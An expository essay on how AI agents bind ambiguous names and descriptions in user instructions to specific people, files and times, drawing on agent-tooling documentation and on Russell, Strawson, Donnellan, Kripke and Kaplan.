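# Referential ambiguity in natural-language instructions to AI agents

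## What it means for an agent to pick the wrong target

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions such as sending messages, editing files and changing records. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which often leaves open who or what they mean. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) gives the example "email Alex about the launch". Suppose the user's company employs Alex Chen on the launch team and Alex Kumar in customer success, and its shared drive holds the current launch plan, last year's plan and a press release for the launch. The user means one Alex, and probably one document. If the agent sends a good email to the other Alex, it has taken the right kind of action on the wrong person.

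### From a name to an identifier

The model inside an agent takes in text and produces text. To send an email, for example, it has to produce a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and fills in the details. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that an application, never the model itself, runs the operation. The result then goes back into the conversation for the model to work from. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies it with context, runs its tool calls and passes questions to the user.

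Usage of the term "harness" varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the harness (the loop that calls the model and handles its requests) from the scaffold (the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from), but also records a broader use in which the harness is everything except the model. The broader use is more convenient for questions about targets, since a badly written tool description or a bug in the loop can each send an email to the wrong recipient.

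For the email to Alex, the exchange might run like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's instruction, along with descriptions of three tools: one searches contacts, one searches documents and one sends email.
2. The model replies with a call, `search_contacts(name="Alex")`.
3. The harness runs the search and returns two records, each with a name, a department and an identifier. Alex Chen is 2051 and Alex Kumar is 3378.
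4. The model replies with `send_email(to=3378, body=...)`.
5. The harness sends the email and returns a confirmation, and the model tells the user that it has emailed Alex.

Between the third and fourth steps, the agent went from using a name to using a number. From then on, the email software works only with the number. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* has a smaller example of the same pattern, in which a search for a user named Jane is followed by a message to user 12345.

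Later steps are unlikely to expose a mistake. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* recommends a strict mode that makes the model's calls conform to the declared format, but 2051 and 3378 both conform. The closing message is little help either. A sample reply in the same guide includes the words "I've sent that email to Bob", but a user with two colleagues called Bob could not tell from this which one received it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome, meaning the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may announce a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. To find out which Alex got the email, someone has to check the recipient field of the sent message.

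### Referents, candidates and bindings

A referring expression is a word or phrase, such as a name, a pronoun, or "the old launch plan", that a speaker uses to pick out a particular thing. The thing the speaker means is the referent. A definite description is a phrase of the form "the X", which speakers use as if exactly one thing fits. The description is incomplete if several things fit unless context narrows them down, as with "the launch document" on a drive that holds three. People use incomplete descriptions all the time, though philosophers disagree about how such phrases pick out one thing.

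The referent depends on what the user had in mind, which the agent can't access directly. The agent has the instruction, any context the harness supplies, and the records it can search. The candidate set is everything that could still be the referent given this information. A binding is the agent's assignment of a referring expression to one particular thing, usually through an identifier such as 3378. A wrong-target action is one the agent carries out on something other than the referent.

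Babu and Indukuri, who study office software, put the idea in symbols. Let *S* be the current state of the environment, E(*S*) all the people, documents and other records in it, and *m* a mention, that is, a referring expression in the instruction. The candidates for *m* are then a subset of everything available:

C(*m*, *S*) ⊆ E(*S*)

The mention is ambiguous when that subset has more than one member:

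|C(*m*, *S*)| > 1

In the example, "Alex" is referentially ambiguous because C("Alex", *S*) = {Alex Chen, Alex Kumar}. The set depends on *S*, so the same word can stop being ambiguous after Kumar leaves the company. It also depends on the rest of the conversation. If the user has just spent ten minutes on Chen's launch slides, Kumar may drop out of the set although he still shares the name. A shared name is therefore a warning sign of ambiguity but doesn't establish it. The same is true of the other look-alikes that Babu and Indukuri catalogue, including successive versions of a document, customer accounts with subsidiaries, and a project name that appears in several systems.

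The hardest judgement is which candidates remain plausible and so belong in the set, and the formula leaves it open. If Kumar has never worked on the launch, two designers could apply the definition correctly and still disagree about whether he is a plausible recipient. One would exclude him and have the agent send the email. The more cautious designer would include him and have the agent ask first.

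Babu and Indukuri also use C(*m*, *S*) for the set of candidates that a search retrieves, which can differ from the set that the words and context leave open. Suppose the contact search covers only the past month's correspondents and returns Kumar alone. Because the retrieved set has one member, the reference is unambiguous by the formula, and the agent emails the wrong man with no sign of an error. An empty set is also unambiguous by the formula, even though it contains no correct binding.

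Many instructions refer to more than one thing. To carry out "Send Alex the launch document", an agent must identify both the person and the document correctly. If two people and three documents could match, there are six possible pairs, and the user meant only one. Sometimes the same evidence helps with both choices. If Chen wrote one of the documents last night for Kumar to comment on, that would help the agent identify both the document and the intended recipient.

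### Other ways for an instruction to be unclear

Philosophers of language might hesitate over the word "ambiguity" for all this. In their stricter usage, an expression is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "Jane's sister will come to visit", where Jane has several sisters, as something people call ambiguous only in a loose sense. The phrase has one clear meaning, and the open question is which woman it concerns. "The launch document" is a case of the same kind. The distinction has a practical side, because a better grasp of English will not tell an agent which of three documents the user wants. It needs facts about the user and the drive. (The encyclopedia entry itself speaks of the "referential ambiguity" of a pronoun in a Thomas Pynchon novel, so the label has some standing.)

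"Mark the bank on the map" has a word-sense ambiguity, since "bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money. If the agent correctly chooses the financial sense but the town has four bank branches, the instruction is still referentially ambiguous, because the user could mean any of them.

The sentence structure of "email the client with the contract" makes it ambiguous. The user may want the contract attached to the email, or may be using "with the contract" to say which client to email. Every word has its ordinary meaning on both readings, but the phrase helps identify the recipient only on the second. An agent that wrongly chooses the first reading can therefore lose its only clue about which client the user meant.

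Vagueness is a separate problem. "Compress any large file in this folder" has only one meaning, and the user need not have a particular file in mind, but "large" has no clear boundary. A two-gigabyte file is large and a one-page memo is not, but a 40-megabyte file may or may not count. A size cutoff would resolve such borderline cases.

An instruction can also leave out information. "Book a meeting room for Thursday" gives no start time or length. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, call an instruction underspecified when it fails to settle which operation to perform, which object to perform it on, or how broad or destructive the operation may be. Referential ambiguity is underspecification about the object, or target. However, an open choice of target is not always a gap. A user who writes "ask one of the reviewers to check this" may be content with any of them,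 in which case the agent cannot pick the wrong reviewer.

Tests of agents do not always separate these cases. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark set in a mobile-phone environment, groups impossible, contradictory and ambiguous tasks together as ambiguity. In its sample task, the user asks for an hour of yoga at 6 p.m. on six consecutive days, and no name or description in the request is ambiguous. A score in this category is therefore a poor measure of how often an agent picks the wrong target.

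### Wrong target, wrong action and overreach

An action has a kind and a target, and an agent can get either one wrong without the other. If the user wanted an email to Alex Chen, there are four combinations:

| | Right target | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| **Right action** | Alex Chen gets the email | Alex Kumar gets the email |
| **Wrong action** | Alex Chen gets a calendar invitation | Alex Kumar gets a calendar invitation |

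Babu and Indukuri use "entity binding failure" only for the top right cell, where the agent selects the correct tool but the wrong entity. "Wrong-target action" covers the whole right-hand column, where the entity is wrong whether or not the tool is correct. An evaluation that checks only the choice of tool would pass both cells of the top row, including entity binding failures, which is the main reason for marking the two choices separately.

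The table does not cover overreach, which is an action wider or more destructive than the instruction called for, even if it includes the right target. If the user asks the agent to let Alex Chen read the current launch plan, and the agent also lets her edit and delete it, the person and the document are right but the permissions are too broad. Ji and colleagues, who test agents on software operations, record overreach separately from wrong targets, and a single run can show both faults. An agent that responds to "delete the old launch plan" by deleting the whole folder deletes the old plan, but also the current plan and the press release.

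Wrong targets and excessive scope overlap somewhat. Under Ji and colleagues' definitions, acting on something that belongs to a different owner can count as a wrong target, but their explanation of excessive scope also mentions crossing into a different owner's territory. The two faults still need different remedies, because asking "which Alex?" doesn't stop an agent from giving the right Alex too much access.

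### Where a binding can fail

The binding of a phrase to its target can fail at six points: the wording, the context, the model's interpretation, the lookup of an identifier, the decision to proceed, and changes in the world before the agent acts.

A user may write "Alex" because they deal with only one Alex at work, so the agent's candidate set is too large. The user may also misdescribe the referent, asking for "the March plan" when the plan they want has April in its title. The candidate set may then leave out the right plan.

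Context can make up for vague wording, but only if it reaches the model. Hugging Face distinguishes short-term memory, which holds the current run's conversation and tool results, from long-term memory, which is stored externally until the harness retrieves it. If the user explained yesterday that Chen is handling the launch and the harness doesn't retrieve that conversation, the model has to choose a target without that information.

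The model can have the right material and still misread it. It might connect Kumar with the launch because of an old email about a different product. It might also take a recipient straight from that email without running a search, and so never find the second Alex.

The lookup turns a reading into an identifier, and two pieces of advice about how to search can conflict. Anthropic recommends tools that search for contacts over tools that list them all, because a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once. Babu and Indukuri want the first search to be broad enough to keep every plausible candidate for later comparison. A search that keeps the text short may be too narrow to do that. Identifiers can also cause errors. Anthropic recommends calling a parameter `user_id` rather than `user`, to make clear that a name will not do, and giving models readable names where possible, since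 they handle long strings of arbitrary characters less well. When the application already knows the target, such as an order the user has picked from a menu, OpenAI recommends that the program fill in the order number so that the model cannot get it wrong.

The agent must then decide whether to proceed. Babu and Indukuri describe a procedure that scores each candidate between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the mention. The agent selects the highest-scoring candidate only if its score exceeds a minimum, τ, and leads the runner-up by more than a margin, δ. Suppose Kumar scores 0.62 and Chen 0.58, with τ at 0.5 and δ at 0.2. Kumar's score exceeds the minimum, but the lead is only 0.04, so the agent should ask the user a clarification question, which settles what the instruction means before the agent acts. Without the margin test, the agent would email Kumar. Sometimes such a guess will be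 correct, and then no wrong-target action has occurred, but Babu and Indukuri still class the action as unsafe if nothing in the instruction or the environment singled out one candidate.

Finally, a correct lookup can go out of date before the agent acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) describes this problem, in which some state changes between an agent's check and its use of the result. Computer security calls it "time-of-check to time-of-use". The paper is mostly about attackers, but its definition covers changes by any outside process, including a colleague's edits. Suppose the agent finds the launch plan and notes its identifier. While it drafts the email, a colleague saves a new plan as a separate file and marks the first one obsolete. The identifier still leads to the first file, which the user no longer wants to send. *Gaia2* includes such changes in its tasks. In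 one, the user is going to view a property with a friend, and the agent must update the calendar event if the friend replies with a different property or time.

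## How a description picks out one thing

Suppose a user's project contains two folders, Drafts and Scans. The user tried to move every file out of Drafts and believes it is now empty, but twelve files failed to move. Scans is empty, but the user has forgotten it exists. Meaning Drafts, the user tells an agent, "Delete the empty folder."

The description fits Scans, but the user means Drafts. If the agent deletes Scans, the folder the user wanted gone is still there. If it deletes Drafts, it destroys twelve files that the user believes are safe elsewhere. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a phrase in this kind of case picks out the thing it describes or the thing the speaker means, though their examples are usually statements rather than commands.

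### Exactly one thing fits

Bertrand Russell, in *On Denoting* (1905), held that a definite description has no meaning by itself. Only the whole sentence has a meaning, and the description disappears when that meaning is stated in full. One of his examples uses Walter Scott's novel *Waverley*. In Russell's analysis, "the author of *Waverley* was a man" means that one and only one entity wrote *Waverley*, and that one was a man.

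The sentence "The empty folder is old" gets the same treatment. Count only the folders in the project for now, and write E for "is an empty folder" and O for "is old":

∃x (Ex ∧ ∀y (Ey → y = x) ∧ Ox)

"The empty folder is old" means that there is an empty folder, that there is no more than one, and that it is old. The first clause is the existence condition, and the second is the uniqueness condition. If no folder is empty, or if several are, the sentence is false.

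The formula does not represent what the speaker has in mind. Since Scans is the only empty folder, whether the sentence is true depends on how old Scans is, even if the speaker is looking at Drafts.

Russell wrote about propositions, which are true or false. A command is neither, but an agent can comply with it or fail to. The obvious extension of his theory is that an agent complies with "Delete the empty folder" if exactly one folder is empty and the agent deletes that one. If Scans is the only empty folder, the agent complies by deleting Scans but not by deleting Drafts. If no folder is empty, or two are, no deletion complies with the command.

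In the same paper, however, Russell noticed that "the present King of France is not bald" has two readings. It can mean that there is a king of France who isn't bald, which is false, or that there is no bald king of France, which is true. He called the description's occurrence primary on the false reading and secondary on the true one.

Commands have the same two readings. On the primary reading of "Delete the empty folder", there is one empty folder and the agent must delete it. On the secondary reading, the agent must ensure that there is exactly one empty folder and delete it. An agent facing two full folders could satisfy the secondary reading by emptying one and then deleting it. If both folders were empty, it could put a file in one and delete the other. No user wants the agent to do either. Exactly one thing in the project must fit the description before the agent starts, and it is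 not the agent's job to arrange this.

### Taking the folder for granted

P. F. Strawson (1950), in *On Referring*, built something like this into his account of "the". On his view, someone who says "The king of France is wise" takes for granted, rather than claims, that France has a king. Cohen (2008) contrasts Russell's theory with Strawson's in terms of entailment and presupposition. For Russell, the sentence entails that France has a king, so it is false if there isn't one. For Strawson, it presupposes a king. If there is none, the sentence is still meaningful, but the speaker has made no statement, and the question of truth or falsity doesn't come up.

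Suppose the Scans folder did not exist, so that no folder was empty. If we extend Russell's account to commands, the user has given an order that no deletion could satisfy. Strawson's account, extended in the same way, implies that the user has tried to give an order and failed.

Russell replied that the choice between "false" and "neither true nor false" was "purely a verbal question", as Tensmeyer recounts in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*. For an agent, he was nearly right. Whether the order is unsatisfiable or void, the agent has no licence to delete anything and should tell the user that no folder is empty. But the two views differ on whether the agent may empty a folder in order to delete it. If the order presupposes an empty folder, making one afterwards comes too late. Russell's theory permits the secondary reading, which would allow this, so something else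 has to exclude that reading.

If Scans is back in the project, the presupposition that the project has one empty folder is true, so on the simplest reading of Strawson the order is valid and its target is Scans. But Strawson also insisted that referring is something people do with expressions, and this user is trying to refer to Drafts.

Strawson later addressed such mistakes in a reply that Keith Donnellan quotes and criticises in *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966). Suppose someone says that the United States Chamber of Deputies contains representatives of two major parties. There is no such chamber, but listeners let the remark pass as true. According to Strawson, they amend the statement to match what they guess the speaker intended, then judge the amended version. An agent could do the same by silently reading "the empty folder" as "Drafts". Amending the Chamber of Deputies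 remark is harmless because only the name was wrong. But the user's mistake about Drafts concerns what the deletion will destroy, and a silent amendment would hide it.

### One table in a world of tables

The example above depended on the assumption that only the project's folders count. An ordinary computer can hold hundreds of empty folders, many in system directories that the user never opens. "Clear the table" has the same problem on a larger scale. There are many tables in the world, so on a strict reading "the table" fails the uniqueness condition and nobody could comply with the instruction.

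Russell noted that people use "the" loosely, as when they speak of "the son of So-and-so" even though So-and-so has several sons. He thought "a son" would be more correct. The same change doesn't help with instructions, because someone told to clear "a table" could comply by clearing the neighbours' table.

Perhaps the speaker has a fuller description in mind and leaves some of it unsaid. "The empty folder" would then be short for "the empty folder in this project", and Russell's conditions would apply to the longer version. But the user might accept either "the empty folder in this project" or "the empty folder I've been clearing out all morning", and may never have chosen between them. Donnellan makes this point against Strawson's amended statements. Either "the United States Congress" or "the lower house of the United States Congress" would repair the remark about the Chamber of Deputies,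 and the speaker might not recognise either as the right title. Donnellan concludes that no single amended statement exists, and his argument also applies to unspoken completions. The choice matters for the agent because "the empty folder in this project" fits Scans, while "the empty folder I've been clearing out all morning" fits nothing, since that folder still has files in it.

The rival explanation is that context restricts the domain, meaning the range of things under discussion. Jason Stanley and Zoltán Szabó defended a version of this in 2000, on which a noun comes with a variable that nobody pronounces and context supplies its value. Moldovan, in *Quantifier domain restriction, hidden variables and Variadic functions*, examines objections to their view together with a related one that Kai von Fintel had proposed in 1994. Von Fintel attached the hidden variable to words such as "every"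 and "the" instead of to the noun. In either version, if context supplies the property of being in the project, written P, the formula becomes:

∃x (Ex ∧ Px ∧ ∀y ((Ey ∧ Py) → y = x) ∧ Ox)

The speaker doesn't need to have any particular words in mind. The same device explains why "every folder has a backup" can be true when the speaker has backed up only the folders in one project.

A restricted domain still has to contain exactly one thing that fits the description, and sometimes it seems not to. Take "Delete the empty folder, but keep the other empty folder." If both folders are in the domain, "the empty folder" isn't unique. If only one is, "the other empty folder" picks out nothing. Defenders of hidden variables can answer that each phrase has its own variable, so the domain can change mid-sentence. This accounts for the sentence's grammar but relies heavily on context, and the view must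 still explain what makes one domain the right one. The project, the open window and the whole disk are all natural choices. If the speaker's intention decides between them, the theory depends on the speaker's mind about as much as its rival does.

Neither explanation makes the description pick out Drafts. Narrowing the domain can exclude Scans, and perhaps it should, since the user has forgotten that Scans exists. But Drafts has twelve files in it, so it isn't empty however the domain is narrowed.

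### Having something particular in mind

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, Strawson objected that Russell had given a single account of "the" when no single account fits all its uses. Donnellan thought that Strawson had not gone far enough, because he and Russell both assumed that one can tell from the sentence how a description in it works. Donnellan argued that the same description in the same sentence can work in two different ways, depending on what the speaker intends.

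In what Keith Donnellan called the attributive use of a description, the speaker says something about whoever or whatever fits it. In the referential use, the speaker has a particular thing in mind and uses the description to get the audience to pick it out.

His best-known example is "Smith's murderer is insane". Someone who finds Smith's body and is appalled by the brutality of the killing might say this with no idea who did it. This use is attributive. An onlooker at Jones's trial for the murder who says the same thing because Jones is behaving strangely in court is talking about Jones, so this use is referential. If it turns out that Smith killed himself, the person who found the body has called nobody insane, but the onlooker has still called Jones insane.

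The martini case shows the same thing for questions. A guest at a party sees a man holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains only water, but the guest has still asked about that man, and someone can answer. Now suppose the chairman of the Teetotalers Union hears that a man is drinking a martini at the union's annual party, and asks the same question. If nobody there is drinking a martini, the chairman's question has no straightforward answer.

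Donnellan also discusses the command "Bring me the book on the table." If the speaker has a certain book in mind and it is lying beside the table, the listener can fetch it and ask whether it is the one the speaker meant. It may well be, and then the listener has fulfilled the order. But suppose the speaker has just heard that someone put a book on a prized antique table, where nothing should be, and wants it removed. If there is no book on the table, nobody can obey the order, and no book nearby could turn out to be the one the speaker meant.

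The user who has been clearing out Drafts uses "the empty folder" referentially, so on Donnellan's account the target is Drafts. A different user might give the same instruction, "Delete the empty folder", just after reading a storage report that lists one empty folder in the project without naming it. That use would be attributive, and the target would be Scans.

A speaker's beliefs are a clue to whether a description is used attributively or referentially, but they do not determine it. Even if everyone in court believes that Jones killed Smith, a speaker can use a description attributively by arguing that whoever killed Smith so horribly must be insane. A visitor who thinks the man on the throne is a usurper can still refer to him as the king by asking the man's followers, "Is the king in his countinghouse?"

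Donnellan says that in a referential use, a name or another description would generally do just as well. An agent could therefore roughly test for this use by asking, "Delete Drafts?" The user who has been clearing out Drafts will probably say yes, but the user with the storage report will want to know whether Drafts is the empty one.

The test has a problem, though, because the first user would be wrong to answer yes. Donnellan treats a description used referentially as a tool for calling attention to something, and the tool is no longer needed once the audience has found that thing. But in this instruction, "empty" is also why the user thinks the deletion will be harmless.

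Another of Donnellan's examples is closer to the folder case. A speaker sees a figure in the distance and asks, "Is the man carrying a walking stick the professor of history?" If the man is actually carrying an umbrella, the speaker has still asked about him. If the figure is a rock, Donnellan thinks the speaker has referred to the rock but asked something that isn't appropriate to ask of it. The reference perhaps fails only if nothing is there, as with a trick of the light. "Delete the empty folder", said of Drafts, resembles the question about the rock, because the user has referred to Drafts but asked for something that doesn't suit what Drafts really is. An agent can therefore identify the right folder and still have a good reason to stop.

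### The words and the speaker

Donnellan suggested that the sentence might be "pragmatically ambiguous", and did not think that his two uses gave it two meanings. He admitted that he was relying on intuition and had no argument. Saul Kripke's *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977) offered a way to accept Donnellan's examples without accepting that they refute Russell.

Kripke distinguished the semantic referent of an expression from the speaker's referent. The semantic referent is what the expression picks out under the rules of the language, given the context. The speaker's referent is what the speaker wants to talk about on that occasion and takes to be the semantic referent. In his example, two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other answers that he is raking the leaves. They are talking about Smith, in a sense,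 but "Jones" is still Jones's name, and their mistake is no reason to think it has a second meaning that picks out Smith.

The same split appears in Donnellan's cases of misdescription. The man with the water is the speaker's referent, which is a separate matter from what the words pick out. Kripke imagines a community whose language fits Russell's theory exactly. Its members will still sometimes mistake water for a martini and say "the man drinking a martini" while looking at a man with a glass of water, and their listeners will look at him too. Since the conversations Donnellan describes would also take place in that language, hearing them in English can't show that Russell's theory is false of English.

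The argument removes an objection to Russell without proving him right, and Kripke himself called his conclusions methodological rather than substantive. The comparison with names is also weak in one respect. "Jones" has a bearer, but Russell doesn't treat "the empty folder" as a name-like unit, since he analyzes it into claims about existence and uniqueness. When a follower of Russell speaks of its semantic referent, they have to mean something like "the one thing that satisfies those claims".

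Scans is the semantic referent of the user's phrase, and Drafts is the speaker's referent. Under the definition of a referent as the thing the speaker meant, the referent is Drafts. That definition is a choice about which folder to call the referent, and it is consistent with Kripke's distinction.

David Kaplan, another philosopher of language, described a case in which the speaker's intention does not determine what he refers to. A man has long had a portrait of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap on his wall. Someone replaces it with a portrait of Spiro Agnew, a US vice president. Without turning to look, the man points at the spot and says that it is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. Kaplan concludes that the man has said this of a picture of Agnew, even though he was thinking of Carnap. The man chose his words correctly but was mistaken about which picture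 was on the wall.

Kaplan did allow a speaker's intention to resolve some ambiguities. Someone who points at his son is also pointing at the boy's jacket and at the dog behind him, and his intention can settle which one he means. In the folder case, one folder is empty and the other isn't, so the description leaves no ambiguity for intention to resolve. By Kaplan's standard, the user has asked for the deletion of Scans while intending something else.

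Here is the target on each account, for the story as told and for the version without Scans:

| Account | Scans is empty, Drafts is not | No folder is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Scans | None: no deletion would comply |
| Strawson | Scans, or Drafts if the listener amends the order | None, unless the listener amends the order |
| Fuller description in mind | Scans or nothing, depending on the unspoken words | None |
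| Restricted domain | Scans, if the domain is the whole project | None |
| Donnellan, attributive use | Scans | None: nobody can obey |
| Donnellan, referential use | Drafts | Drafts |
| Kripke | Scans for the words, Drafts for the speaker | Nothing for the words, Drafts for the speaker |

### When the words and the user's meaning diverge

An agent can act without settling this dispute. When the words fit one thing but the user seems to mean another, the agent can treat the mismatch as evidence that somebody has made a mistake, and so as a reason to check.

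According to Donnellan, people who use a description referentially normally believe that it fits, because a wrong description would mislead their audience. If the user seems to mean Drafts, and Drafts isn't empty, then probably either the user is wrong about what Drafts contains or the agent is wrong about which folder the user means. In the first case, deleting Drafts would destroy files the user wants to keep, and in the second, it would remove the wrong folder. Either way, the agent shouldn't delete Drafts yet. Deleting Scans isn't safe either, since the user may never have meant that folder.

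Some splits are harmless, so this rule has exceptions. The visitor who asks the usurper's followers about "the king" has made no mistake, and neither has a team that still says "the new office" years after moving in. Other splits come from mistakes that don't matter. A guest who knows that the man's glass contains water can still say who he is. The folder case is different because the user is mistaken about the very property that made the deletion look safe, and a deletion may be hard to undo.

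The method also catches less than it seems to. An agent notices a mismatch only if it works out separately what the description fits and what the user seems to mean. If it just searches for folders with no files, it finds Scans and has no reason to suspect that the user means Drafts. An agent that relies on the conversation instead will pick Drafts and may never check whether it is empty. And if the user had typed "Delete Drafts" under the same false belief, the words and the intention would agree, and the twelve files would still be lost.

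A more basic objection is that Donnellan's theory makes the target depend on the user's intentions, which the agent can't access. The agent can verify whether a folder is empty, so on this view it should delete Scans, the folder that literally fits the description.

Human listeners don't have access to intentions either. The person who finds a book beside the table makes a sensible guess and asks. Leth (2020), in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, goes further and argues that hearers are always concerned with the speaker's referent. This is the referent as the speaker presents it when the two are cooperating, and as the hearer perceives it when they are in conflict. If Leth is right, an agent that falls back on whatever literally fits the description isn't doing what listeners ordinarily do.

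The public referent, a notion from Smit (2018), *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, suits the agent's position better. It is the thing that publicly available cues indicate the speaker means. If the conversation has been about clearing out Drafts, the public referent is Drafts, even if the user was privately thinking of a third folder, Temp, and gave no hint of it. An agent that then deleted Drafts would have acted on the wrong target, but no human listener with the same cues could have been expected to do better. The public referent is the most that any listener can aim for without asking, and probabilistic models of listeners likewise treat the cues as evidence of what the speaker means.

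The reply shows that agents and people face the same kind of problem, but they don't always have the same evidence. A colleague at the next desk may have watched the user drag files out of Drafts all morning, while the agent may have received only a single sentence. But the agent can count the files in every folder before it answers, which the colleague probably wouldn't bother to do. Kaplan remarked that whoever switched the portraits would understand perfectly what the man at the wall was trying to say, because that person knows both what is on the wall and what the man thinks is there. An agent that handled the failed move is in the same position, because it knows that Drafts still holds twelve files and has good reason to think the user doesn't know this.

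## Roles, times and the words "I" and "you"

On Monday 2 March, a user tells an agent, "Every Friday, send the sales report to the Northwind account manager." Northwind is a customer, and Priya Shah is its account manager. On Thursday 12 March, Tom Reed takes over from her. The next report is due the following day.

The agent has to work out which day counts. Exactly one person fits the description on each of those days, unlike in the case of the two colleagues called Alex. On the role reading, a description refers to whoever or whatever fits it when the agent acts, here Tom. On the object reading, it refers to whoever or whatever fitted it when the user spoke, so Priya keeps receiving the report.

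### The post or the person

Write M(*x*, *t*) for "*x* is the Northwind account manager at time *t*". Let *t*₀ be the moment the user gives the instruction and *t*₁ the moment the agent acts. The role reading picks out the *x* for which M(*x*, *t*₁) holds, and the object reading picks out the *x* for which M(*x*, *t*₀) holds. Over four weeks, with some further bad luck for Northwind, the recipients are:

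| Friday | Who holds the post | Role reading | Object reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Priya | Priya | Priya |
| 13 March | Tom | Tom | Priya |
| 20 March | Nobody, since Tom has resigned | Nobody | Priya |
| 27 March | Two people share it | Unclear | Priya |

The first run goes to Priya under both readings, so checking it doesn't tell the user which one the agent adopted. On the last two Fridays, first Russell's existence condition fails and then his uniqueness condition, and an agent that follows the role reading has to stop. An agent that follows the object reading could email Priya every week for a year after she has left for a competitor, and no software would report an error. The object reading can still look more dependable, because it never runs into the failures that stop the role reading.

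A weekly report to an account manager is presumably meant to help run the account, which favours the role reading. If the user had added "she asked me for these numbers", the object reading would be more natural. Both readings remain possible even if the user has nobody particular in mind, as in Donnellan's attributive use, because a user who doesn't know who holds the post can still mean whoever holds it today.

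Philosophers draw a similar contrast between *de dicto* ("about what is said") and *de re* ("about the thing") readings. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2023) illustrate it in *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* with a sentence saying that in 2010 the pope was a native speaker of German. On the de dicto reading, "in 2010" applies to "the pope", so the sentence is about Benedict, who was pope that year. On the de re reading, it is about the present pope, who was Francis when they wrote. The role reading is de dicto, with the time of the action in place of 2010, and the object reading is de re.

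Schouten and colleagues tested language models on 500 such cases, each with two candidate readings and a fact that ruled one of them out. GPT-4, answering directly, got every de dicto case right but only 20% of the de re ones. Reasoning step by step raised the de re figure to 67%. In one failure, the correct reading was that the current head of Prague 6, a city district, had been born in Třebíč. GPT-4 rejected it because she was not yet head in 2001, although the reading didn't require her to have been. These models are long out of date, but the test was also easier in one respect than the Northwind instruction, where no fact rules out either reading.

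Schouten and colleagues had to leave certain verbs out of the descriptions in their test, because "is head coach" and "was head coach" would have revealed the answer. This suggests that a user can make an instruction clearer by including such a verb, as in "whoever is account manager by then".

Saul Kripke's notion of a rigid designator helps explain what happens when an agent turns the description into an identifier. A rigid designator picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. The name "Priya Shah" is rigid. If the company had given Tom the post from the start, her name would still have picked out her, while "the account manager" would have picked out him. Kripke was concerned with how things might have been, but the contrast also applies to how they change over time. An employee number works like a name, so an agent that binds the phrase to Priya's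 number on Monday and reuses that number every week has adopted the object reading, whether or not anyone chose it. By contrast, if the company has a mailbox that it hands over along with the post, binding the phrase to that mailbox preserves the role reading.

### Drafts, meetings and failing tests

At ten in the morning, when the latest draft is draft 4, a user writes, "At five, send the client the latest draft." At three, a colleague saves draft 5. If draft 5 corrects a price, an agent that pinned draft 4's identifier at ten will send the old price. But if draft 5 contains the colleague's rude comments about the client, an agent that waits until five to look will send those. Pinning early excludes later changes whether or not the user would want them.

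Sometimes the agent's own work changes what an instruction refers to. Suppose a user says "fix the failing test" when only the login test fails, and the agent's repair breaks the logout test, so that the phrase now describes the logout test. If the agent reinterprets the phrase after each edit, it could go on to work on every test in the suite, changing code the user never mentioned. The agent can prevent this by recording at the outset that the phrase means the login test. But if a colleague repairs that test before the agent starts, an agent that relies on the record may edit code that already works.

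An agent should treat the date and the meeting in "tomorrow's meeting" differently. If the user writes at 11:50 p.m. on Monday and the agent starts work twenty minutes later, "tomorrow" still means Tuesday. The agent should calculate the date from the time on the user's message, or it will act on Wednesday's meeting. If the organiser then moves Tuesday's meeting to Thursday, a user who asked for a printed agenda probably still wants the agenda for that meeting. A user who asked the agent to cancel the meeting because they would be travelling on Tuesday no longer has a reason to cancel it.

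An agent could keep the identifier, the user's original words and the time of the lookup, then repeat the lookup just before it acts. If draft 4 is still the latest at five, both readings refer to the same draft and the agent can send it. If the results differ, the agent at least knows it has to choose between them. The comparison doesn't detect changes to an object's contents, since draft 4 keeps its identifier when somebody edits it.

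Stored notes raise the same problem, and designers of agent memory have adopted incompatible rules for it. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, requires each note to make sense by itself, with references to people and times filled in. The prompt for the memory system *TiMem* (2026) tells the model to keep phrases such as "last week" and never convert them to dates. This avoids arithmetic mistakes, but anyone who reads the note later must know when the phrase was used. *Memory-R2* (2026) leaves the conversion to the model that answers questions, which calculates the date from the memory's timestamp, not the time of the question. In a worked example in the prompt for *HERO* (2026), a person called Manry mentions on 15 March going to the vet "yesterday", and the prompt gives 15 March as the correct date of the visit, although "yesterday" would ordinarily mean 14 March.

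### "Send it to me"

"Yesterday" is an indexical, as are "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". David Kaplan distinguished two kinds of meaning in these words. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an indexical's character is a fixed rule, but its content can change with the context. The rule for "I" is that it refers to whoever is speaking or writing. When John and Mary each say "I am hungry", they follow the same rule, but John has said that John is hungry and Mary has said that Mary is. Kaplan thought the rule holds even when someone says "I" while pointing at another person.

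"Me" is therefore never ambiguous in the way that "Alex" is, as long as the agent knows who said it. Agents can lose that information when they pass instructions on. Suppose Dana tells her assistant, "Find the launch budget and send it to me." The assistant finds the file and forwards the words "send it to me" to a second agent that controls email. The assistant is the author of this new message, so by Kaplan's rule "me" now refers to the assistant. The message also omits "the launch budget", the phrase that explained "it". The second agent might return the file to the assistant, or take "me" to mean the owner of the email account and send the budget to an administrator. In either case, Dana may not receive the file.

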